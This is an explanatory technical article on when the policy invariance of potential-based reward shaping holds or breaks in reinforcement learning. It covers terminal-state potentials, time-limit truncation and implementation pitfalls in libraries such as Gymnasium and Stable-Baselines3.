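# How the policy invariance of potential-based reward shaping breaks in practice

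## What the theorem guarantees and what it assumes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training so that the agent gets feedback long before it completes its task. But the agent may learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. To prevent this, potential-based reward shaping restricts the form of the extra reward. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and at every step the agent receives the discounted change in potential as its extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding rewards of this form does not change which ways of behaving are best.

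Ordinary training programs often break the proof's conditions, and shaping can then change which behaviour is best. Even when every condition holds, shaping affects what an agent learns along the way, and an agent whose training ends early may never reach the best behaviour. Telling these two problems apart requires knowing the theorem in some detail.

### The decision problem

The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the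 agent got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. When an agent follows a policy it produces an episode, a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the return of the episode is the discounted sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the return. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The value V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. V* and Q* are these quantities for an optimal policy. Given Q*, an agent can behave optimally by picking the action with the largest Q* in each state.

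Learning these quantities is slow when rewards are sparse, meaning that most steps carry no reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that earns a reward only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place. Until the arm happens to complete all three steps, every attempt earns the same reward, however close it came.

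### The bicycle that rode in circles

In the late 1990s Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. In the first stage it had to learn to stay upright, and its only signal was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. Randløv (1998) describes the set-up in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article. The agent received the bicycle's lean and the position and motion of the handlebars, and it chose how hard to turn them and whether to shift its weight. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Agents fell about 500 times on average before they could keep their balance for 1,000 seconds. Learning was difficult partly because a fall may follow several turns of the handlebars, some of them sensible, and the agent cannot tell from the punishment which turn was bad.

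In the next task in Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, the agent had to balance and also drive to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their report quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. It earned the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

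Klassen reduces the case to four states in a row that lead to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If every step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, a step forward yields 2 and a step back still yields −1, so an agent gains 1 each time it goes back and forth. If it does this for long enough, it collects more than the reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes this, because going back and forth then yields −2, as it did before the bonus. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four states produce these bonuses and penalties automatically, because each step adds the new state's potential minus the old state's.

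### The theorem and why it is true

Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent trains on the sum R + F, but its designers judge it on the task reward R alone. Ng and colleagues proved that if F is potential-based, a policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R, whatever the transition probabilities and task reward. They also proved that this form is necessary without further knowledge of the task, because any other shaping reward makes a worse policy look optimal in some task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace a similar sufficiency result to a 1975 operations research paper by Porteus.

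For example, suppose an agent goes from A to B to C and then to the goal, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 2 for A, 4 for B, 6 for C and 0 for the goal.

| Step | Shaping reward | Weight in the return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 | 1 | 1.60 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.26 |
| C to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.81 | −4.86 |

The contributions add up to −2, which is minus the potential of A. In symbols the sum is

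[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(C) − Φ(B)] + γ²[γΦ(goal) − Φ(C)] = γ³Φ(goal) − Φ(A).

The potential of B comes in with a plus sign when the agent arrives there and goes out with a minus sign, and the same weight, when it leaves. So does the potential of C. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For an episode of any length T, only the two ends survive:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

A detour does not change the discounted sum of the shaping rewards. If the agent goes from C back to B, returns to C and then enters the goal, its shaping rewards are 1.6, 1.4, −2.4, 1.4 and −6, and their discounted sum is again −2. Bahrpeyma warns against the common overstatement that a loop under potential-based shaping earns nothing. Single steps in a loop can earn a good deal, like the 1.4 for each move from B to C. But the agent cannot increase its discounted shaping return over the whole episode by looping, whereas the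 bicycle agent could.

The same cancellation works from any state onward. Let the agent start in s, take any action a and then follow any policy. The shaping rewards from there on add up to −Φ(s), and therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s),

where the dash marks the shaped task. Suppose the goal in the example pays a task reward of 10 and other steps pay nothing. In C, the step into the goal has an optimal Q-value of 10. The step back to B has 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, since the agent then needs two more steps to reach the goal. With shaping the two values are 4 and 2.1. Both have dropped by 6, the potential of C, and the gap between them is still 1.9. The amount that shaping subtracts depends on the state but not on the action, so the order of the actions stays as it was.

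The proof in Klassen's slides takes another route and arrives at the same identity. It starts from the Bellman equation, which expresses the optimal Q-value of an action as the expected next reward plus the discounted optimal value of the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the expectation, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again. The result is

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ],

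with the maximum over the next action a′. This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in the place of the optimal Q-value. The equation has one solution, so Q* − Φ is the shaped task's optimal Q-value.

### What the proof takes for granted

For the potentials of B and C to cancel, the γ in the shaping reward must equal the γ with which the learner discounts later rewards. Otherwise arrival at B adds one multiple of Φ(B) and departure subtracts a different one. The rewards must also reach the learner unaltered. The last step in the table has a reward of −6, and a program that raises every reward below −1 to −1 removes most of the penalty needed to cancel the earlier bonuses. The potential must also be a fixed function of the current state, so that the value added on arrival equals the value subtracted on departure. If the potential also depended on the action, it would subtract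 different amounts from different Q-values and could reorder them.

The remaining term is the one at the end, γ^T Φ(s_T). It is zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. It also vanishes if the episode never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, meaning that its values stay between two fixed limits. Jenner and colleagues state their version of the theorem for this unbounded horizon. Without a bound on the potential, the term may not vanish. If the potential doubled at every step, for example, then with γ = 0.9 the term would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step. With γ = 1, discounting does not shrink the term. For that case Klassen lists stricter conditions: every policy must eventually reach a final state that it cannot leave and that gives no further reward, and this state must have zero potential. If the end term does not vanish, for instance because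 a task has two goals with different potentials, it can make the worse goal the better choice.

Applying the theorem to an actual agent requires the further assumption that the agent's algorithm finds an optimal policy of the shaped problem. The theorem compares only the shaped and unshaped decision problems, not the algorithms used to solve them. Many algorithms fall well short of this, either because training ends or because the critic, the learned value estimate they use to judge actions, cannot fit the shaped values accurately.

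### Measuring what fails to cancel

When one of the conditions on the rewards fails, a single number records the damage to an episode. Add up, with discounting, everything the learner received on top of the task reward, and then add the starting potential. Call the result the residual, D:

D = F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + Φ(s₀).

In the table, the shaping rewards come to −2 and the starting potential is 2, so D = 0. If the goal had a potential of 8 instead of 0, the last shaping reward would be 1.2 instead of −6, and D would be 0.729 × 8 ≈ 5.8. When the shaping rewards have the exact form, D equals the end term γ^T Φ(s_T). The definition also covers clipped or rescaled rewards, because it uses the rewards the learner actually received.

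The residual gives a limit on how much harm shaping can do to the optimum. Write J(π) for the expected task return of a policy π, and J′(π) for its expected return with shaping. From the definition of D,

J′(π) = J(π) + (average D under π) − (average starting potential).

A policy has no influence on where episodes start, so the last term is the same for all policies. Now let p be a policy that is optimal with shaping and q one that is optimal for the task. Since p is optimal with shaping, J′(p) is at least as large as J′(q). The starting potentials drop out, and what remains is

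J(q) − J(p) ≤ (average D under p) − (average D under q) ≤ largest D − smallest D.

A policy that is optimal under the shaped reward therefore loses at most the spread of D in task return. This bound depends on how much D varies, not on how large it is. A residual of 100 in every episode would do no harm, and a residual that ranges from 0 to 1 can do more damage than one that ranges from 50 to 50.1. The bound is also nearly tight. Suppose one route has a task return of 5 and a residual of 0, and another has a task return of 4 and a residual of 1.1. The shaped reward favours the second route by 0.1, and an agent that takes it loses 1 in task return, when the bound allows a loss of 1.1. The same inequality also gives a test for safety. If every deterministic policy that is not optimal falls short of the optimum by more than the spread of D, shaping cannot make any of them optimal under the shaped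 reward.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate a bound of this kind for an agent navigating a small grid. Episodes stop after 324 steps if the agent has not reached the goal, and γ is 0.99. When an episode is cut off, the end term has a weight of 0.99³²⁴, about 0.04. They conclude that shaping can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 0.08 times the largest absolute value of the potential. If the potential is never positive, such as minus the distance to the goal, the end term never changes sign, so the spread of D is at most half of that.

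### Three meanings of "invariance"

Authors use "policy invariance" for claims of different strength. The 1999 theorem states that shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but its proof shows more. If D is zero on every episode, shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies. Müller and Kudenko (2025) describe the guarantee in this stronger form. The equal shift also means that a policy 0.5 below the optimum on the task is still 0.5 below it with shaping, a point that the notes in *Reward Shaping* make about near-optimal policies.

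When D varies, one of the two claims can hold while the other fails. For example, three policies with task returns of 10, 6 and 5.5 and average residuals of 0, 0 and 1 have shaped returns of 10, 6 and 6.5, apart from a shared constant. The best policy is still the best, but the other two have changed places. This matters because training seldom ends at the optimum, and someone choosing between the second and third policies by shaped return would pick the worse one.

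The theorem allows shaping to change the course of learning, including which mistakes the agent makes, their order and the number of steps learning takes. There would be no reason to use shaping otherwise, and Ng and colleagues report that well-chosen potentials cut learning time substantially. The extreme case is a potential equal to the optimal value function V*, which in the example is 8.1 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. Every correct step then has a total reward of exactly zero, and the step from C back to B has a reward of 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9, which is exactly how much that mistake lowers the task return. The agent can therefore learn how bad each error is immediately, without waiting to reach the goal. In practice, potentials are guesses at V*, because anyone who knew V* would already have solved the task.

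In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that shaping has exactly the same effect on learning as adding Φ(s) to the starting Q-values of each state s. The proof applies to agents that store their Q-values in a table and choose actions based only on the differences between those values.

A good potential gives the agent a head start, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one. Suppose a designer gets the sign wrong and assigns lower potentials to states nearer the goal, with zero at the goal itself. The shaping terms still telescope, so D is still zero and the optimal policies are unchanged. But the shaping will at first steer the agent away from the goal, and if training is short, the agent may finish with a worse policy than it would have learned without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found a milder contrast in their grid tasks. On a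 map with a line of lava, a potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit, although both had the form the theorem requires.

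## Potentials at terminal states that are not zero

A terminal state is one where the task itself ends, such as a goal or a fatal hazard. If terminal states have nonzero potentials, the shaping rewards of an episode may not cancel, and an agent can learn to prefer the wrong ending. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) explains how this happens and which potentials prevent it.

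### The term left over at the end

The potentials of the states in the middle of an episode cancel, and only those of the two ends remain. For an episode that starts in s₀ and stops in s_N after N steps, this gives Grześ the identity

shaped return = task return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting term is harmless because no policy can change where an episode starts. But as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the agent's actions help determine where the episode ends. They also help determine N, and therefore the weight γ^N.

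The return weights the last reward of the episode by γ^(N−1), so a nonzero terminal potential has the same effect as adding γΦ(s_N) to the task reward for entering s_N. The agent is therefore trained on a different task, in which each terminal state has its own bonus or penalty.

### Two goals with the wrong potentials

Grześ gives an example with one decision. From a state with zero potential, the agent can enter goal g₁, which has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or goal g₂, which has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering g₂ is clearly the better choice. With shaping, the two returns are

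g₁: 0 + 1000γ

g₂: 100 + 10γ

The agent prefers g₁ if 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, or γ > 10/99 (about 0.101). Discount factors used in practice are far higher. With γ = 0.99, the shaped returns are 990 and 109.9, so an agent that maximises shaped return gives up a task reward of 100.

Less extreme potentials than those in the example can also flip the order. It flips as soon as γ times the difference in potential exceeds the difference in task reward. With γ = 0.99, a potential of 112 for g₁ would be enough. The problem can also arise when the designer hasn't misjudged any goal. If the potential measures closeness to the goal, a pit right beside the goal has nearly the same potential as the goal, so an agent that falls in receives nearly the same bonus.

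This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which for γ below 1 concerns a process that never ends. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent stays in g₁ after arriving. It receives 900 for arriving and then γ × 1000 − 1000 = −100 on every later step. The discounted sum of these penalties is −900, which exactly cancels the bonus. If the training program ends the episode at the goal, the agent never receives the penalties and keeps the 900.

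For γ = 1, Ng and colleagues required the shaping reward to be zero in goal states. Grześ observes that this condition applies to steps out of a goal, and an episode that ends at the goal has no such steps. The goal's potential affects the shaping reward one step earlier, when the agent enters the goal.

### A repair that moved the problem

In a 2010 doctoral thesis, Grześ had proposed a different remedy, setting the shaping reward to zero on the step into the goal. This works in the example because that step is the only one with a shaping reward, so the returns go back to 0 and 100.

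Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step stops working if the agent passes through another state before the goal. Suppose the state before g₁ has a potential of 1,000 and the state before g₂ has a potential of 10. On the way to g₁, the agent receives 1000γ for arriving in the first of these states and nothing after that. On the way to g₂, it receives 10γ and then the task reward, worth 100γ, for a total of 110γ. The agent now prefers the wrong goal for every positive γ. Leaving out the last shaping reward also leaves out the subtraction of the second-to-last potential, so the leftover term becomes γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)). Even a task with a single goal can go wrong this way, because the agent can choose which state to enter the goal from.

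Setting the potential of the final state to zero while keeping the shaping reward does work. The last step then has a shaping reward of γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s), where s is the state before the end. On the route to g₁, the agent receives 1000γ and loses 1000γ. On the route to g₂, it receives 10γ, loses 10γ and keeps the 100γ from the task.

In the slides of a talk on the paper, Grześ lists the three rules together. They differ in what they leave in the return, apart from the harmless −Φ(s₀):

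| Rule | Leftover term |
|---|---|
| No shaping reward on steps out of a goal | γ^N Φ(s_N) |
| No shaping reward on the step into a goal | γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)) |
| Zero potential at the goal | none |

The rule applies to the state in which a particular episode stops. The same state can keep its usual potential in an episode where the agent only passes through it. Potentials that come from a formula or a trained network are often nonzero everywhere, so the program has to set them to zero at the last step. Forbes and colleagues describe the result as a potential that also depends on time. It has its usual value until the last step of the episode, whenever that comes, and is zero there. Grześ extends the rule to episodes that stop at a time limit, which raises further questions because the task has not ended there.

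A program that uses bootstrapping can get the same result by keeping the goal's potential Φ(g) and setting the goal's value in the shaped task to −Φ(g) instead of the usual zero. This value follows from the identity V′ = V − Φ that holds elsewhere, since no rewards follow the goal and V(g) is therefore zero. The learner's target for the last step is then R + γΦ(g) − Φ(s) − γΦ(g) = R − Φ(s), the same as when Φ(g) is set to zero. The error in the two-goal example comes from combining a nonzero terminal potential with a terminal value of zero.

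Recent work on shaping routinely uses the zero rule. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives it as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, includes it in a proposition on policy invariance. TACO's potential is the correctness of the answer the agent would give at a given point in its reasoning, and its training signal is the potential after a tool call minus the potential before it. For the signal to cancel over a whole episode, a later step would have to subtract the potential after the call. The paper does not claim full invariance for its training procedure and offers the proposition only as an argument for the form of the signal.

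The robot simulator OmniGibson has a reward function, *potential_reward*, that gives the agent the plain change in potential on every step, including the last. The potential is typically the distance to the goal, and the reward is the amount by which the agent reduces it. Without discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a robot that fails close to the goal receives more than one that fails far away. This changes the task, although a designer may want that, and the documentation does not promise policy invariance.

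A nonzero potential at the end of a trajectory can also be useful. R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with it, ends its planned trajectories at any state the agent has not explored enough. It assigns these states the highest possible value so that the agent will try them. Grześ shows that if they all had zero potential, shaping would not change exploration. Non-negative potentials keep the algorithm optimistic about these states, and giving the more promising ones higher potentials leads the agent to try them first. The task's own terminal states still need a potential of zero.

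With several learners, a nonzero terminal potential can change the equilibria of the game as well as one agent's preference. Grześ gives a two-player example in which a large potential on an ending with a reward of −10 creates a new Nash equilibrium there, an outcome that neither player can improve on by changing strategy alone.

### One constant for every terminal state

If the problem is caused by different goals having different potentials, giving all goals the same potential might be enough to fix it. Grześ examines this for a task with γ = 1 in which every episode reaches a terminal state, using a linear program (the maximisation of a linear expression under linear constraints).

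The unknowns are the numbers λ(s, a), the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′, the expected task return is the sum of

λ(s, a) T(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′)

over all states, actions and next states. The constraints make sure that the numbers describe possible behaviour. Write in(s) for the expected number of arrivals in s and out(s) for the expected number of departures. Then

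- in(s) = out(s) for every state that is neither the start nor terminal,
- out(s₀) − in(s₀) = 1, since the agent begins there,
- in(g), summed over all terminal states g, is 1, since every episode ends once.

Shaping adds the sum of λ(s, a) T(s, a, s′) [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] to the objective. Now collect the terms that contain the potential of one particular state. Each arrival adds the potential and each departure subtracts it, so an ordinary state contributes Φ(s) × [in(s) − out(s)], which is zero. The start contributes −Φ(s₀). A terminal state has only arrivals, and in(g) is the probability that the episode ends in g. The whole contribution of shaping is

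Σ Φ(g) in(g) − Φ(s₀),

with the sum over terminal states. Grześ leaves −Φ(s₀) out of the printed result, which makes no difference to the argument because the term is constant.

If every terminal state has the same potential C, the sum is C because the probabilities add up to 1. The agent cannot change it, so the optimal policies stay the same. If the potentials differ, the agent can raise the sum by ending more often in states with high potential. In the two-goal example with γ = 1, let p be the probability of entering g₁. The task return is 100(1 − p), shaping adds 1000p + 10(1 − p), and the total is 110 + 890p. The total is highest at p = 1, where the agent always enters g₁, the wrong goal.

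The argument depends on every episode ending. If some policy can avoid all terminal states, it never receives C, so the constant changes how attractive ending is relative to continuing.

With γ below 1, the constant can change the optimal policy even when every episode ends. It adds γ^N C to the return of an episode that lasts N steps, so a positive C favours shorter episodes. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent can reach one exit on step 10 for a reward of 1, or another on step 100 for a reward of 10. The task returns are 0.91 and 3.70, so the far exit is better. If both exits have a potential of 10, shaping adds 9.04 to the first return and 3.66 to the second. The totals are then 9.96 and 7.36, and the agent takes the near exit.

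A negative C favours episodes that end late or never end. If a single goal has a reward of 5 and a potential of −10, entering it amounts to a reward of 5 − 9.9 = −4.9. The agent can reduce this loss by delaying the last step, and avoid it by never finishing. If all episodes have the same fixed length, γ^N is the same for all of them and the constant is harmless again. Bahrpeyma gives the general condition, that the end term must not depend on the agent's actions, and treats zero potentials as the standard way to meet it.

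### What the agent receives on the last step

Setting the terminal potential to zero makes the final shaping reward −Φ(s), which is often much larger in magnitude than the other shaping rewards. If potentials are negative, such as the negative of the distance to the goal, the agent receives a bonus for any ending, including a fatal one. If they are positive, it receives a penalty even for reaching the goal.

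Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, noticed the bonus in a simulated office where an agent has to fetch and deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations. Delivery earns a reward of 1, and breaking a decoration ends the episode with no task reward. A reward machine, a small diagram of the task's stages, sets the potential to −0.9 before the agent has the coffee, −1 while it carries the coffee, and 0 at any ending. The agent therefore receives a shaping reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee and 1.0 for breaking one while carrying the coffee.

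This looks like an invitation to break things, but with γ = 0.9 the shaping rewards come to the same sum however the episode goes:

| What the agent does | Shaping rewards | Discounted sum | Discounted task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a decoration on step 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wanders for 5 steps, then breaks one | 0.09 five times, then 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wanders forever | 0.09 on every step | 0.9 | 0 |
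| Fetches coffee on step 4, delivers it on step 8 | 0.09 three times, 0, 0.1 three times, then 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.48 |

An agent that immediately breaks a decoration receives in one step the same total shaping reward that the others receive over many steps. The four episodes differ only in their task reward, which is higher when the agent delivers the coffee.

Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted to give bad endings a different potential from good ones, but they note that the theory requires all endings to share one value. Since their examples use γ = 0.9 and episodes of varying length, that value has to be zero, as it is in their method. A potential of −5 for a broken decoration would act as an additional penalty of 4.5. If the agent's moves always succeed, this penalty would not change the best policy, which avoids decorations anyway. But if the agent sometimes slips, the penalty could make it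 take longer detours than the task reward justifies. A designer who thinks a bad ending deserves a penalty can put it in the task reward, which makes it an explicit part of the goal.

The bonus can be large compared with the reward for progress. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate it for a grid with lava, where the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The step towards the goal still earns as much shaping reward in total, because it leads to a state with a potential of about −0.38, from which later shaping rewards add another 0.38 after discounting. But the agent has to learn about those later rewards, whereas it receives the bonus for the lava immediately. They therefore predicted more deaths early in training, and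 found them in their experiments.

With positive potentials, the step that completes the task can have a negative reward even when it is the best choice. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, the potential of C is 6 and γ is 0.9. If the task reward at the goal is 5, the agent receives 5 − 6 = −1 for moving there from C. If it stays in C instead, it receives 0.9 × 6 − 6 = −0.6 on every step, which adds up to a discounted sum of −6 if it stays there forever. Reaching the goal is therefore better by 5, which equals the task reward.

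## Episodes cut off by a time limit

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the agent has reached neither a goal nor a hazard. Under Grześ's rule, the potential of the last state would be zero here too. That is correct for some learners and wrong for others, depending on whether the learner counts the rewards the agent could still have earned after the cut-off.

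### Limits that belong to the task and limits that serve training

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of a time limit. In some tasks, the limit is part of the task itself, and the agent should collect as much reward as it can before then because nothing afterward counts. In others, the agent should do well indefinitely, and designers stop episodes early only to give it more varied experience by restarting it somewhere else.

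The best behaviour depends on whether the time limit is part of the task or only used in training. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to move forward. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the robot could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gains distance if the task ends there, but if the task continues, the robot falls over. When they trained it for a task with no time limit, using episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

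A learner that bootstraps moves its estimate for a state towards the target R + γV(s′), where V(s′) stands for all the rewards still to come. If the task ends in s′, there are none, so the target is R. If a time limit used only for training cuts the episode off there, the target should still be R + γV(s′). Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

They compared the options on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and episodes stop after three steps. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which bootstraps from the highest Q-value in the next state. An agent that observed the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stayed put, which is best if the limit is part of the task. An agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off always headed for the goal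 worth 50, which is best if the limit is not part of the task. An agent without either change headed for the nearest goal even when it had too few steps left to reach it.

The last agent's mistake comes from averaging two different targets. In a cell two moves from the larger goal, the target for a step towards it is −1 + 0.99 × 49 ≈ 47.5 if there is time left, and −1 if the episode stops there. A third of these steps ended the episode, so the value settled at about 31.3. The step therefore looked worthwhile even when the agent did not have time to reach the goal.

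### How training libraries report a cut-off

A learner can treat the two endings differently only if the environment reports which one occurred. OpenAI Gym, a widely used library of training tasks, originally had a single signal, *done*, for both. Since version 0.26, it has had separate signals for termination and truncation. The Farama Foundation now maintains the library as Gymnasium, and the foundation's *Handling Time Limits* tells programmers to leave out the value of the next state only after a termination. A limit that belongs to the task counts as a termination, and the agent's observation must then include the remaining time.

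The single signal misled many programmers. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly. (DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table.)

Stable-Baselines3, a library of learning algorithms, now handles time limits by default. When a time limit truncates an episode, its code for collecting experience in PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, adds γ times the critic's value of the last observation to the last reward (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*). According to the documentation, the library's off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience and include DQN, also handle time limits properly, and users can switch this handling off. But the environment has to report the truncation,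 since the learner otherwise takes the cut-off for the end of the task. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* reminds users to report it in custom environments.

Shaping code can also use the wrong state. Stable-Baselines3 runs several copies of an environment at once and restarts each copy as soon as its episode ends. As Stable-Baselines3's *Vectorized Environments* explains, the observation returned on the last step is therefore the first observation of the next episode. The real last observation is stored separately as *terminal_observation*. Suppose the potentials of A, B and C are again 2, 4 and 6 and γ is 0.9. If the time limit ends an episode as the agent moves from B to C, and the next episode starts in A, code that uses the returned observation computes a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2 instead of 1.4. Code that computes the shaping reward inside each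 copy, before the restart, avoids this error.

### The right potential at the cut-off

Let the last step lead from s to s′ with a task reward of R. A learner that trains on shaped rewards learns the shaped value V′ = V − Φ. If it bootstraps at the cut-off and the program keeps the potential of s′, the target is

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = R + γV(s′) − Φ(s).

This target equals the unshaped target minus Φ(s), as on every other step. The shaped value of s′ already includes the −Φ(s′) that later shaping rewards would have contributed if the episode had continued. If the program sets Φ(s′) to zero in the shaping reward, it removes the bonus of γΦ(s′) for arriving in s′ but leaves the subtraction that the bonus would have canceled, so the target is wrong by −γΦ(s′).

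The opposite holds for a learner that treats the cut-off as a terminal state with value zero. Setting the potential of s′ to zero gives the correct target, R − Φ(s). Keeping the potential adds γΦ(s′) to the target, and nothing cancels it because the learner counts no value after the last reward. This leaves a residual of γ^N Φ(s_N) in the episode's return, as in Grześ's identity for terminal states.

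In the running example, let the episode start in A and stop after two steps, when the agent arrives in C. The goal is one step further and pays 10, so V(C) = 10 and V′(C) = 10 − 6 = 4. The four possible combinations give these targets for the step from B to C:

| Learner's treatment of the cut-off | Potential of C | Target | Correct target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstraps from C | kept at 6 | 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 0 |
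| Bootstraps from C | set to 0 | −4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.4 | 5 | −5.4 |
| End worth zero | set to 0 | −4 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 |
| End worth zero | kept at 6 | 1.4 | −4 | +5.4 |

In the bottom row, the residual of the whole episode is 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, which is the error of 5.4 discounted by one step.

In all four rows, the potential in the last shaping reward plus the shaped value the learner uses for the last state must equal the task value it would use without shaping. With bootstrapping, the sum is Φ + (V − Φ) = V. If the learner gives the last state a value of zero, the potential must also be zero, so the sum is 0 + 0 = 0.

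Zeroing the potential of a state from which the learner bootstraps can change what the agent prefers. Suppose B also has an exit that ends the task with a reward of 8, while going on to C is worth 9. Shaping changes these values to 4 for the exit and 5 for C, so C is still the better choice. But if the agent cannot observe the clock, and a fraction p of its moves from B to C fall on the last step of an episode, the average target for moving to C is 5 − 5.4p. When p exceeds about 0.19, this target is below 4 and the agent takes the exit. With positive potentials, the error penalizes the agent for being in a promising state when time runs out. With negative potentials, such as minus the distance to the goal, the error acts as a bonus that is largest far from the goal.

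Keeping the potential without bootstrapping does harm in a problem that Pardo and colleagues use to illustrate task limits. In a safe state, the agent can stay for no reward or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. It can't leave the trap, and it receives a reward of −1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. A designer might reasonably give the trap a potential of −2 and the safe state a potential of 0. If the program keeps these potentials at the limit, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the last-moment jump earns 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, while staying earns 0, so the agent never jumps. If the program sets the potential to zero at the limit, the jump earns 1 and the agent takes it.

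Monte Carlo methods such as REINFORCE do not bootstrap. They learn from the sum of the rewards in each episode, so every cut-off counts as an end with value zero, whatever the purpose of the time limit. The potential there must therefore also be zero, so that the best policy of the shortened task is the same with and without shaping. The agent still misses the rewards it would have earned after the cut-off. If the limit only served training, the agent may therefore learn the wrong behaviour, as it would have without shaping.

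Bootstrapping works only if the learner has a good estimate of the last state's value. Pardo and colleagues make this point about time limits in general and recommend varied starting states when episodes are too short for the agent to explore everything. Shaping adds another problem. Suppose the agent only ever reaches C when time runs out, so it never acts from there. A tabular learner then never updates its value for C. If that value started at zero, it stays at zero instead of settling at 4, and the target for the step from B is 1.4. The bottom row of the table has the same number for the same reason, which is that nothing cancels the bonus for arriving in C. The code is correct in this case, but the learner has no experience from which to learn the subtraction.

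Programmers can check their code by setting every task reward to zero and training on the shaping reward alone. If the potential matches the treatment of the cut-off, and terminal potentials are zero, the shaped value of every state the agent has explored should settle at −Φ(s). If they don't match, the values of states near the cut-off settle at other numbers.

### Why the published rules conflict

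Grześ justifies the zero rule by explicitly assuming that learning algorithms must give the last state a value of zero, because no actions or rewards follow it. The rule is right under this assumption, but the assumption does not hold for a learner that bootstraps at the cut-off, which gives the last state the value of the rewards still to come.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also require a potential of zero when a time limit truncates an episode. They argue that terminal states must have Q-values of zero, and that without a zero potential the last potential would stay in the return because no later step subtracts it. Both reasons apply when the learner treats the final state as worth zero. If the learner bootstraps from that state instead, its value estimate for the state subtracts the last potential.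 Müller and Kudenko do not state whether their learners bootstrapped at the cut-off.

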